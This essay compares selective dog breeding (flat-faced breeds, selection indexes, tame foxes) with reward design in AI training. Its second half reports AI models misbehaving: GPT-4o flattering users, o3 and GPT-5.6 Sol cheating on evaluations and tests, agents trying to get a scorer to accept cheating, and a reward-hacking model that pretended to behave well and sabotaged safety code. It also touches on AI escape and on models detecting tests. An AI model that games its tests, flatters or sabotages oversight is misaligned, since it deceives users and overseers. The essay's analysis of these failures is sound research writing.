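The breeder would easily notice the change in the muzzle. The change in breathing is much harder to notice, because the average puppy breathes about as well as a dog at the 37th percentile of the previous generation. But if the same values held for five generations, the average dog would breathe worse than about 95% of the original population. In practice, selection reduces genetic variation, which changes the values, so the formula is most reliable over a few generations.

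The dogs' breathing would get worse even if the breeder measured every muzzle perfectly. This differs from the example of the developer who picked the best of a thousand answers, where the problem came from errors in the score.

Genetic correlations arise mainly because one gene can affect several traits, and partly because neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together. Anatomy also explains much of the breathing trouble in flat-faced dogs. Selection shortened the bones of the face much more than the soft tissue inside it, so the palate and tongue crowd the airway.

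### Flat faces

Vets call short-skulled dogs such as pugs and bulldogs *brachycephalic*. Many have brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, or BOAS, a chronic condition in which soft tissue blocks the airway. Researchers usually measure how flat a face is by the craniofacial ratio. *Are Brachycephalic Dogs Really Cute?* defines this as muzzle length divided by cranium length, and counts dogs with a ratio of 0.5 or less as brachycephalic. The median pug has a ratio of 0.08, which would mean a muzzle about 1 cm long on a 12 cm cranium.

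For *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health* (2015), Packer, Hendricks and colleagues measured 700 dogs of many breeds, then checked their findings in 154 short-faced dogs. Brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS) occurred only in dogs whose muzzles were less than half as long as their craniums. Among these dogs, the risk rose steeply as the muzzle got shorter. Thick necks and obesity increased it further.

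This is a case of extremal Goodhart, where a proxy is harmless over the usual range but harmful far outside it. A breeder who shortened his dogs' muzzles a little would have seen no BOAS, and might reasonably have concluded that short muzzles were safe. The worked example is too simple in this respect, because it assumes a steady loss in every generation.

People were also slow to measure the harm. Packer and colleagues note that the syndrome was already named for the short skull thought to cause it, but that nobody had properly quantified the link. By then, breeders had been selecting for flat faces for more than a century. Owners often don't recognize the problem either. In a 2012 survey, Packer, Hendricks and Burn asked owners about the breathing of dogs that vets had examined. Of the 31 owners whose dogs had BOAS, 18 said their dog had no breathing problem. Many of them had noticed the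 snoring and wheezing but apparently thought it was normal for the breed. The sample is small, but it suggests that owners' satisfaction with their dogs would be a poor measure of how well the dogs can breathe.

#### Comparing breeds and comparing dogs

Dog breeds differ in more than muzzle length, so comparing breeds can't establish by itself that short muzzles cause breathing problems. Comparing dogs of the same breed is a better test. *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)*, a 2017 study of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs, found a weak link between BOAS and the craniofacial ratio (muzzle length relative to skull length) in only one of the three breeds. It did find supporting evidence that thick necks are a risk factor.

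This doesn't rule out the flat face as a cause. Nearly all the dogs within each of these breeds have very short muzzles, so muzzle length varies too little to be a good predictor of which ones have the disease. For the same reason, height doesn't tell you much about who is the best player on a professional basketball team. The craniofacial ratio also measures the outside of the head, while many of the blockages are further back in the airway. *BOAS in the Boston Terrier*, a study of another flat-faced breed, found that affected dogs had relatively shorter muzzles than healthy ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The affected dogs also had wider skulls, but their necks were only slightly thicker, with an average ratio of 0.63 compared with 0.62.

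Together, these studies make it likely that very short muzzles cause much of the disease, but that other features determine which pugs and bulldogs have it worst. A pug breeder who selected for slightly longer muzzles might see little improvement in breathing, because muzzle length is only a proxy for a clear airway.

#### Illness and lifespan

O'Neill, Sahota and colleagues (2022), in *Health of Pug dogs in the UK*, compared the veterinary records of 4,308 pugs with those of 21,835 other dogs. The pugs had about 1.9 times the odds of having at least one recorded disorder in a year. Of the 40 disorders compared, 23 were recorded more often in pugs and 7, including aggression, less often. The odds of BOAS, a breathing disorder of short-faced dogs, were about 54 times as high in pugs, and the odds of an ulcer on the eye about 13 times as high. The BOAS figure is partly a matter of definition,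 since most of the other dogs had longer faces, and vets may also look for it more carefully in pugs. The difference in eye ulcers is harder to attribute to such causes.

*Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) used records of more than 580,000 British dogs, nearly half of which had died. The median lifespan was 11.2 years for flat-faced breeds and 12.8 for breeds with medium-length faces. Among pedigree dogs, small long-faced females had the longest median lifespan (13.3 years) and medium-sized flat-faced males the shortest (9.1). The figures are observational, and breeds with different faces also differ in other ways that affect how long they live.

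In the same study, pedigree dogs had a longer median lifespan than crossbreeds, 12.7 years compared with 12.0. Other studies have found the opposite, and the crossbreeds' ages and origins may be less well recorded. Still, the result suggests that selective breeding doesn't always harm dogs; a lot depends on the traits breeders select for.

#### What was the proxy?

A flat face is a proxy even though many buyers want one for its own sake, because they wanted a dog that was also a healthy companion. Few wanted one that can't breathe properly. Breed standards, the written descriptions that judges use at dog shows, rewarded the face without giving health enough weight. Such a standard is a misspecified reward because it can rank a wheezing dog with the right head above a healthy dog with a slightly longer muzzle.

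A breed standard can also go wrong without the dogs exploiting it. Pugs' breathing got worse because it was genetically linked to a trait people were selecting for, and nobody was selecting against poor breathing. The boat that circled in a lagoon, by contrast, found a way to score without racing, which looks like cheating.

### The breeders' repair

Farm animals have the same problem, and their breeders have a standard remedy. In *The Genetic Basis for Constructing Selection Indexes* (1943), the geneticist Lanoy Hazel described how to combine several traits into one score, the *selection index*. The breeder first decides how much an improvement in each trait is worth, and then works out how much weight each measurement should have in the score. The formula for the weights is

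b = P⁻¹Ga

where a is the list of values the breeder puts on the traits, and b is the list of weights for the measurements. G is a table of how the traits vary together genetically. P is a similar table for the measurements themselves.

The weights in b differ from the values in a because some measurements say more about an animal's genes than others, and because a measurement of one trait can carry information about another. Return to the invented example, and suppose for simplicity that muzzle length and breathing are uncorrelated in the measurements, since differences in diet and exercise happen to hide the genetic link. If both measurements are in standard deviations, P drops out of the formula, and the weights are

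- muzzle: 0.5 × (value of a short muzzle) − 0.155 × (value of breathing)
- breathing: 0.3 × (value of breathing) − 0.155 × (value of a short muzzle).

The 0.5 and 0.3 are the heritabilities, and −0.155 is h_X · h_Y · r_G. If the breeder again keeps the top 5%, these are the changes per generation, in standard deviations:

| How the breeder selects | Shorter muzzle | Breathing |
|---|---|---|
| By muzzle only | 1.03 | −0.32 |
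| By an index that values breathing at nothing | 1.08 | −0.49 |
| By an index that values both equally | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| By an index that values breathing twice as much | 0.11 | +0.44 |

If a breeder who had been ignoring breathing starts to value it as much as a short muzzle, breathing nearly stops getting worse, and muzzles still get shorter at about four-fifths of the original speed. But to improve breathing, he has to give up most of the progress on muzzles.

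The index that includes breathing measurements but assigns breathing no value does more harm than one that leaves breathing out. In this example, a dog that breathes badly is more likely to carry genes for a short muzzle, so an index designed only to shorten muzzles gives bad breathing a positive weight. Measuring breathing therefore protects dogs only if the breeder also puts a value on it, and a wrong value does more harm when the selection method is more accurate.

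Hazel's method does not supply these values, so livestock breeders usually take them from prices, such as what a farmer earns from an extra litre of milk or loses when a cow fails to get pregnant. Breeders have still left out traits that mattered. In the second half of the twentieth century, American dairy cows gave more and more milk while their fertility declined. The US Department of Agriculture added a measure of how long cows stay productive to its main index in 1994, and one of fertility in 2003. The decline in fertility then levelled off and partly reversed. These additions worked, but they came only after farmers had seen the harm and someone had found a way to measure it.

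In dogs, easy breathing has no market price. A breeder, a show judge, a buyer and a vet may all value it differently, and the dog has no say. An index also covers only the traits someone has put in it. Any other trait with a genetic link to the index can still get worse, as breathing did when the breeder selected dogs only by their muzzles. For example, adding breathing to the index doesn't protect a dog's eyes unless the genes that improve the index happen to benefit the eyes too.

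Better measurements also help. Vets can grade a dog's breathing by listening to it before and after brief exercise, rather than relying on the shape of its head. Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, adapted this test for 14 breeds, from the Chihuahua to the Boxer, and used it on 898 dogs. Researchers had previously studied BOAS intensively in only three breeds. Breathing is much closer than head shape to what owners care about, but testing each dog takes time and a trained person.

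### Breeding for friendliness

Selection has also worked very well in dogs. Their ancestors were wolves, and most dogs now live peacefully with people, including small children. Some of this comes from upbringing, but much of it is inherited. Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies. The wolf puppies had spent much more time with people, who fed them by hand and slept beside them. Even so, the dog puppies were about 30 times as likely to approach a stranger.

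Wolves became dogs at least 15,000 years ago, and the process may have begun without deliberate breeding. Wolves that were less afraid of people could have fed near human camps and left more offspring. Nobody recorded this process, so researchers usually turn to foxes for a record of deliberate selection for friendliness.

#### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment near Novosibirsk with 130 silver foxes from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and took over after his death, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The researchers tested each young fox repeatedly by offering it food while trying to stroke and handle it. They then bred only from the tamest, typically no more than 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females. They did not train the foxes, and they limited the animals' contact with people,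 so that any change in behaviour would come mainly from their genes.

By the sixth generation, some of the foxes whimpered for attention and licked the researchers like dogs. These foxes made up 18 percent of the total by the tenth generation and 70 to 80 percent by the late 1990s. This is very fast for a change in behaviour, but the selection was also severe, with an intensity of roughly 1.7 by the figures above, averaged over males and females.

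Trut also reported changes that nobody had selected for, including floppy ears, curly tails and white patches in the coat. Many domestic animals have similar features, and the foxes became the best-known evidence that selecting for tameness produces all of them as side effects.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) dispute this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs taken there decades before Belyaev's experiment show foxes with white patches and tame behaviour. So some of the supposed side effects were already present, and in a small population such features can become more common by chance. Lord and colleagues also argue that researchers have not shown that domestic animals in general share a fixed set of features.

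The critics accept the main result, that Belyaev's foxes became tamer under selection. But the foxes didn't start out as wild animals, so the experiment probably makes taming a wild species look easier than it is. It is also weaker evidence for the side effects of selection than many popular accounts suggest. Flat-faced dogs provide better evidence, because researchers know how the dogs' anatomy causes disease.

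Belyaev wanted foxes that were friendly to people, so he tested how they behaved when a person reached out to touch them. This was much closer to his goal than judging a dog's head at a show is to testing whether the dog is a good pet. It was still a proxy, since a fox in a cage with food in front of it is in an unusual situation.

#### What breed predicts

Morrill, Hekman and colleagues (2022), in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*, tested whether modern breeders have shaped dogs' behaviour as thoroughly as their heads. They used owners' answers about 18,385 dogs and DNA from 2,155 of them. Many of the dogs were mixed-breed, which helps to separate the effects of a dog's genes from what owners expect of a breed.

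Most of the behavioural traits were partly heritable, but breed explained only about 9 percent of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs. It was somewhat better at predicting how readily a dog follows commands, and almost useless for predicting how easily a dog is provoked. Owners' answers are a rough measure of behaviour, which would make any real effect of breed look smaller. Still, breed predicts a dog's appearance far better than its temperament.

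This makes sense if modern breeders mostly selected for looks. Most breeds are less than 200 years old, while friendliness to people is much older and common to nearly all breeds. So dogs became friendly long before kennel clubs existed, over thousands of years in which people lived with them, saw how they behaved, and had good reason to get rid of the ones that bit.

### Is training an AI like breeding?

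Writers on AI have more often compared training to natural selection than to dog breeding. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that training can leave an AI system with aims very different from the ones it was trained for. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people ended up caring about sex, among other things, and then invented birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect similar surprises from AI systems, with much worse consequences.

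Natural selection also raises a worry about selfishness. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes natural selection as ruthlessly competitive and notes that altruism and cooperation evolve only in specific circumstances. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection, since they vary, each generation builds on the last, and the market eliminates the failures. A forum post also titled *the selfish machine* agrees, but argues that these conditions are only a minimum and don't imply that the result will be selfish. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit traits, and differ in how many puppies they have, but people often choose which dogs breed and can favour docile ones.

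In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because people can shape training deliberately. He argues that breeding is a better analogy, and that it suggests a "much more tentative conclusion". He thinks humans bred to be friendly and *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept correction, would quite likely be so across the whole range of behaviour seen in people today. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding at every stage, he thinks it would plausibly fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

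These are intuitions about an experiment that nobody will run, and Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument. The foxes give the first prediction some support, at least for friendliness, but no experiment comes close to testing the second. Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky on the point that matters most for reward design. He thinks there is probably no reward function we would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about rewards that get smarter alongside the system in training.

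#### Side effects in neural networks

Neural networks have something very like a correlated response. A training step changes the network's numbers in the direction that raises a score X fastest. For a small step, the change in some other behaviour Y is approximately

ΔY ≈ η · (∇X · ∇Y)

where η is the size of the step. ∇X is a list of how much X would rise if each number in the network rose slightly, and ∇Y is the same list for Y. To combine them, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the changes that raise X mostly lower Y, the sum is negative and Y gets worse, just as with a negative genetic correlation. A developer can calculate this for any behaviour she can measure. For a behaviour that she hasn't thought of measuring, she is in the same position as the pug breeder.

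Side effects of this kind can be large. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for or been told about. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The model was trained to imitate examples, without a reward, so this is evidence about narrow training in general. Few people would have guessed that training on insecure code would make a chatbot hostile, whereas a breeder could guess that shortening a dog's face might affect its nose.

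#### More precise than breeding

Breeders have to wait for useful variation to turn up by chance, and then choose between whole animals. They don't need to know which genes make a dog sit on command, and they can't adjust those genes one by one. Training, by contrast, calculates how each number in the network affects the score and adjusts all the numbers at once. Developers can also test a model in millions of situations, including ones they design to expose bad behaviour, and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Training on text has taught language models to write English well, a language nobody could breed a dog to speak.

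This greater precision is a large advantage over breeding if we know what to reward, but a danger if the reward is misspecified. The second row of the table above is a small example, in which a more accurate method for the wrong goal made the dogs' breathing worse. Whether the precision should make us hopeful therefore depends on how good the reward is, and we can't learn that from dog breeding.

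#### A familiar animal

Breeders have produced dogs that struggle to breathe, even though they started from an animal they knew well. Each change starts from a functioning dog, whose body and instincts people have observed for thousands of years, and a few dozen generations can only change it so far. The network behind a language model starts as random numbers. It has learned from a vast amount of human text by the time developers train it with rewards, but they understand much less about it than breeders understand about dogs.

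Selection can also produce surprising traits when the selector can't see them. A bright orange tiger in a green forest is conspicuous to us but well hidden from deer, its prey, because deer can't easily tell orange from green. AI developers may be like the deer, because they select for good behaviour on the tests they have and can't see differences that those tests don't detect.

How much this should worry us depends partly on how networks generalise. Very many networks would pass any given set of tests, and most of them might behave badly elsewhere. But training seems to favour relatively simple solutions, which often work well on new examples, and this is why neural networks are useful at all. It is still unclear whether the simplest way to pass the tests is also the one developers want. The answer can depend on details of the training that nobody thought about, as with the character in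 CoinRun that ran to the right and ignored the coin.

The comparison to dogs may also be less reassuring than it seems, because we chose dogs knowing that their domestication had succeeded. People have domesticated only a small fraction of animal species, and have failed with others, such as zebras, that look like promising candidates.

#### An animal with power over its breeder

A dog's friendliness has only ever had to hold up while people have power over it. Owners control the food, the doors and the lead, and they can have a dog put down if it bites. Breeders have never had to find out how a dog would behave if it could overpower everyone around it. The worry about very capable AI systems concerns situations in which a system has many more ways to get what it aims for and people can no longer stop it.

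Testing for this is difficult. Developers can gradually give a system more freedom and watch what it does, but good behaviour with a little power is weak evidence of how it would behave with much more. They can also stage a situation in which the system seems to have real power, but a capable system may detect that it is a test.

Christiano's partial answer is that nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI would require a sudden jump in intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more capable. They could then correct problems at each stage, as a breeder does in each generation, and use AI systems nearly as capable as the new one to help supervise it. He also thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance. This makes the comparison with careful breeding more apt, provided that developers proceed in small steps and check the results.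 But even a system that became capable gradually might suddenly get its first real chance to escape human control.

Dog breeding gives us good reason to expect that a narrow reward in AI training will change things nobody scored, and that people will take a long time to notice. It also gives us some reason to think that selecting directly for good behaviour works, as long as conditions stay similar to those during selection. We can learn very little from it about a system far more capable than the people who trained it, because even a badly bred dog is far less capable than its breeders.

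## What have badly specified rewards done in AI systems people use?

People now discover some badly specified rewards in AI systems within a week, because a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in two days. Others still take months to discover. By comparison, breeders had been selecting dogs for flat faces for more than a century before anyone properly measured the effect on the dogs' breathing.

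In four cases from 2025 and 2026, the record is clear enough to trace the behaviour back to a reward. A chatbot flattered its users, several models began mentioning goblins unusually often, and coding agents passed their tests without doing the task. In the fourth case, an experiment, a model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often rewards go wrong. Most of the accounts come from the developers, and outsiders can't check the training data or the rewards. Companies also have little reason to investigate a reward that worked, so we don't have similar accounts of the successes.

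### Flattery in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most users. The new version praised people excessively, fuelled their anger, agreed with their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

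OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to the mix of rewards. The company trains ChatGPT on several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

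A small change in the weights can be enough to do this. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. (These numbers are invented.) If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

- honest answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w
- flattering answer: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

The two answers score the same when the weight w is one third. At 30 percent, the honest answer scores 7.1 and the flattering one 6.9. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores 7.2 and the honest one 6.8, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

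OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and the company reported no experiment that removed one change at a time. But the best outside account supports its explanation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

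#### Why the tests didn't catch it

The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But none of the tests required for release measured flattery, although Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had developed such a test in 2022. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

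Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI tested several versions of the update on users and chose the one whose answers they preferred and that made them more likely to come back daily. OpenAI therefore relied on users' approval twice, as part of the reward in training and then to help choose which finished version to release. This made the trial a poor check on the reward, because a model that had learned to please users would do well in it.

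Users began to complain as soon as the update came out. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also added tests for flattery to its release process, promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is probably a better proxy for their interests than a thumbs-up, though still an imperfect one.

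The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, including the version OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of them.

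OpenAI released a less flattering model, GPT-5, in August 2025, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company under such commercial pressure will find it hard to ignore users' approval, even after seeing what can go wrong.

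### The goblins

ChatGPT used to have an optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI wanted it to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, and rewarded answers in this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

The first sign came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to include the word. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

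With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became more common again, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

OpenAI then compared answers the model gave to the same task during training, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. Nobody had intended to reward these words. They were presumably one way of sounding playful, so they became more common as the model became more playful, much as breeding for one trait can also change traits correlated with it.

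#### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on. Yet during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off, though from a lower starting point. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses this word more often in its later attempts.
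4. Developers reuse some of the model's attempts as examples for it to imitate.
5. Imitating these examples makes the model even more likely to use the word.

The next round of training then starts with more mentions of goblins than the last one. If each round raised their frequency by half, three rounds would more than triple it. The fourth step also helps explain how the habit could spread beyond the Nerdy setting to later models. Developers may reuse a good answer without the instruction that produced it, and the model then learns to mention goblins without that instruction. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the frog mentions were relevant.

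OpenAI didn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test of this explanation. The explanation is still convincing because the reward gave higher scores to responses with creature words, and the use of those words rose in parallel inside and outside the Nerdy setting.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The instruction, which Willison (2026) recorded on 28 April, was never to mention goblins, pigeons or various other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously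 relevant". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a puzzled post about this line from the same day. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

Using the word "goblin" occasionally does no harm, and the habit is unusually easy to measure because a developer only has to count a word. Even so, the developer took about four months after the first count to remove the reward. A habit such as sounding slightly too confident could spread through the same loop and would be much harder to search for.

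### Code that passes its tests

People who use a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code with little supervision, want software that works. Developers commonly train these agents with a reward for passing automatic tests, but an agent can sometimes change the tests themselves. Wang and colleagues' survey distinguishes this from flattery, in which a model exaggerates a feature that raters like.

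METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often AI models, mainly OpenAI's o3, cheated in evaluations by METR, a nonprofit that tests such models. On one set of tasks, METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7 percent of attempts. On another set, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task in that set o3 cheated at some point in every attempt. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could see exactly how its work would be scored in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder.

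Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race, o3 could often identify when it was doing something its users didn't want. When METR asked whether its plan to cheat on one task followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them, and o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, it cheated in 14 attempts out of 20. METR knew of only one case of similar cheating by the people who had tried its tasks, although they were paid more for better scores.

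METR's scores were not the reward used to train o3. METR takes the cheating as evidence of what the model had learned from similar tasks in training, which is plausible but indirect. The measured rates of cheating may also be too low. METR searched a set of another model's attempts for cheating in two ways, by looking for unusually high scores and by having a language model read the attempts. The two searches found five cases in total, but only two cases appeared in both.

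An agent can also pass the tests without cheating and still do poor work. METR (2026) asked software maintainers to judge code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark. The code came from agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. This shows that passing the tests is a fairly weak proxy for useful work. It doesn't show that the agents were incapable of better code, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

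#### A small number of bad examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle to compare passing a test with real success. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and the answer is easy to check. But the model can also edit the files that contain the puzzle and its test, so it can pass without solving the puzzle. The researchers rewarded models for passing and separately recorded whether they had found a real solution.

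Only two of the eight models trained this way learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle even though the reward had an obvious loophole, a kind of success that is rarely investigated afterward.

Khalifa and colleagues next trained the models that hadn't cheated to imitate 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, then gave them the same training as before. About 1.2 percent of the solutions, fewer than 200, involved cheating, which o4-mini had occasionally done when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers had included these because they followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test.

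After this, several of the models learned to cheat. The two that changed most cheated in over 96 percent of their final answers, and the habit carried over to other coding problems. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, still almost never cheated, and some smaller models cheated less than 20 percent of the time. So a reward that is fairly safe for one model can lead another to cheat almost every time, depending on what each has learned before. The bad examples also spread the same way the goblins did, through model outputs that developers reused for training.

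How often agents cheat also depends on the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 pieces of work by four coding agents on tasks that they could complete honestly. It found no case where an agent had marked a test to be skipped, or where the agent's version of the tests passed but the original tests failed. Like o4-mini, agents may cheat mainly when they can't find an honest solution. If so, people will see more cheating as they give agents harder work.

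#### Eleven hours or 270

By June 2026, cheating had made it difficult to say how capable a model was. METR measures a model's *time horizon*. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about two hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

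| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Judging by other benchmarks, METR thought the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

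METR also took some comfort from how openly the model cheated, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious misbehaviour. It said it might worry more about a future model that cheated much less, since that model might have learned to hide its cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

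METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August 2026, they found that the agents had spent days trying to get an evaluation's scorer to accept cheating (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

METR warns in its 2025 report that punishing detected cheating in training also rewards any cheating the detector misses, so a model may learn to cheat more subtly. It suggests using the detector to find loopholes and then closing them in the scoring code, which is slower but improves the reward itself. METR also praises OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol on what it writes while reasoning, because such training would encourage the model to conceal its intentions.

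### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

MacDiarmid and co-authors (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that cheats on coding tests can learn something broader than a bad habit about coding tests. They first taught a model about ways to cheat, for example by training it on documents that described them. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. They wanted the model to write working code, but rewarded it for passing the tests.

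The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to behave badly on tests that had nothing to do with passing coding tasks. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with people who had bad intentions and pretended to be better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chats made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

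Anthropic did not release this model, and the researchers had made cheating unusually easy to learn, so the experiment shows that real training tasks can produce this effect, but not how common it is in released models.

#### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

MacDiarmid and co-authors also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*, and Anthropic has since used it in training Claude.

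Giving a model permission to cheat can, surprisingly, make it behave better. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to ignore what people want more generally. If the instructions allow cheating, the model is still following them when it cheats, so cheating is less likely to change how it behaves when nobody has asked it to.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a similar idea without reinforcement learning. They trained models to imitate bad examples, including code that passed one visible test and failed others, and added to each example a request for the bad behaviour it showed. When they later asked for code in the normal way, these models cheated less and gave more correct solutions than models trained without the added request. Two of the four requests they tried made one model better than it had been before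 training, although every example was a cheat, presumably because it learned from the examples to follow instructions and write valid code.

The exact wording of the request matters a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, the training examples showed a model agreeing with users' solutions to maths problems. Telling the model to "behave" as if the solution was correct worked well, and much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Wichers and colleagues found that the best requests were generally those that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training, which gives developers a rough way to choose between them.

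#### Behaviour that returns on cue

Inoculation may partly hide the bad behaviour instead of preventing it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with a similar title, trained models on insecure code while telling them they were malicious. The models behaved well under normal instructions. But telling them they were evil brought the bad behaviour back fairly easily, and telling them they wrote *secure* code also brought back some of it.

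In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern more widely. They revisited training examples that had seemed harmless, in which users asked for insecure code for a security class. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 still behaved badly when a question mentioned an educational purpose.

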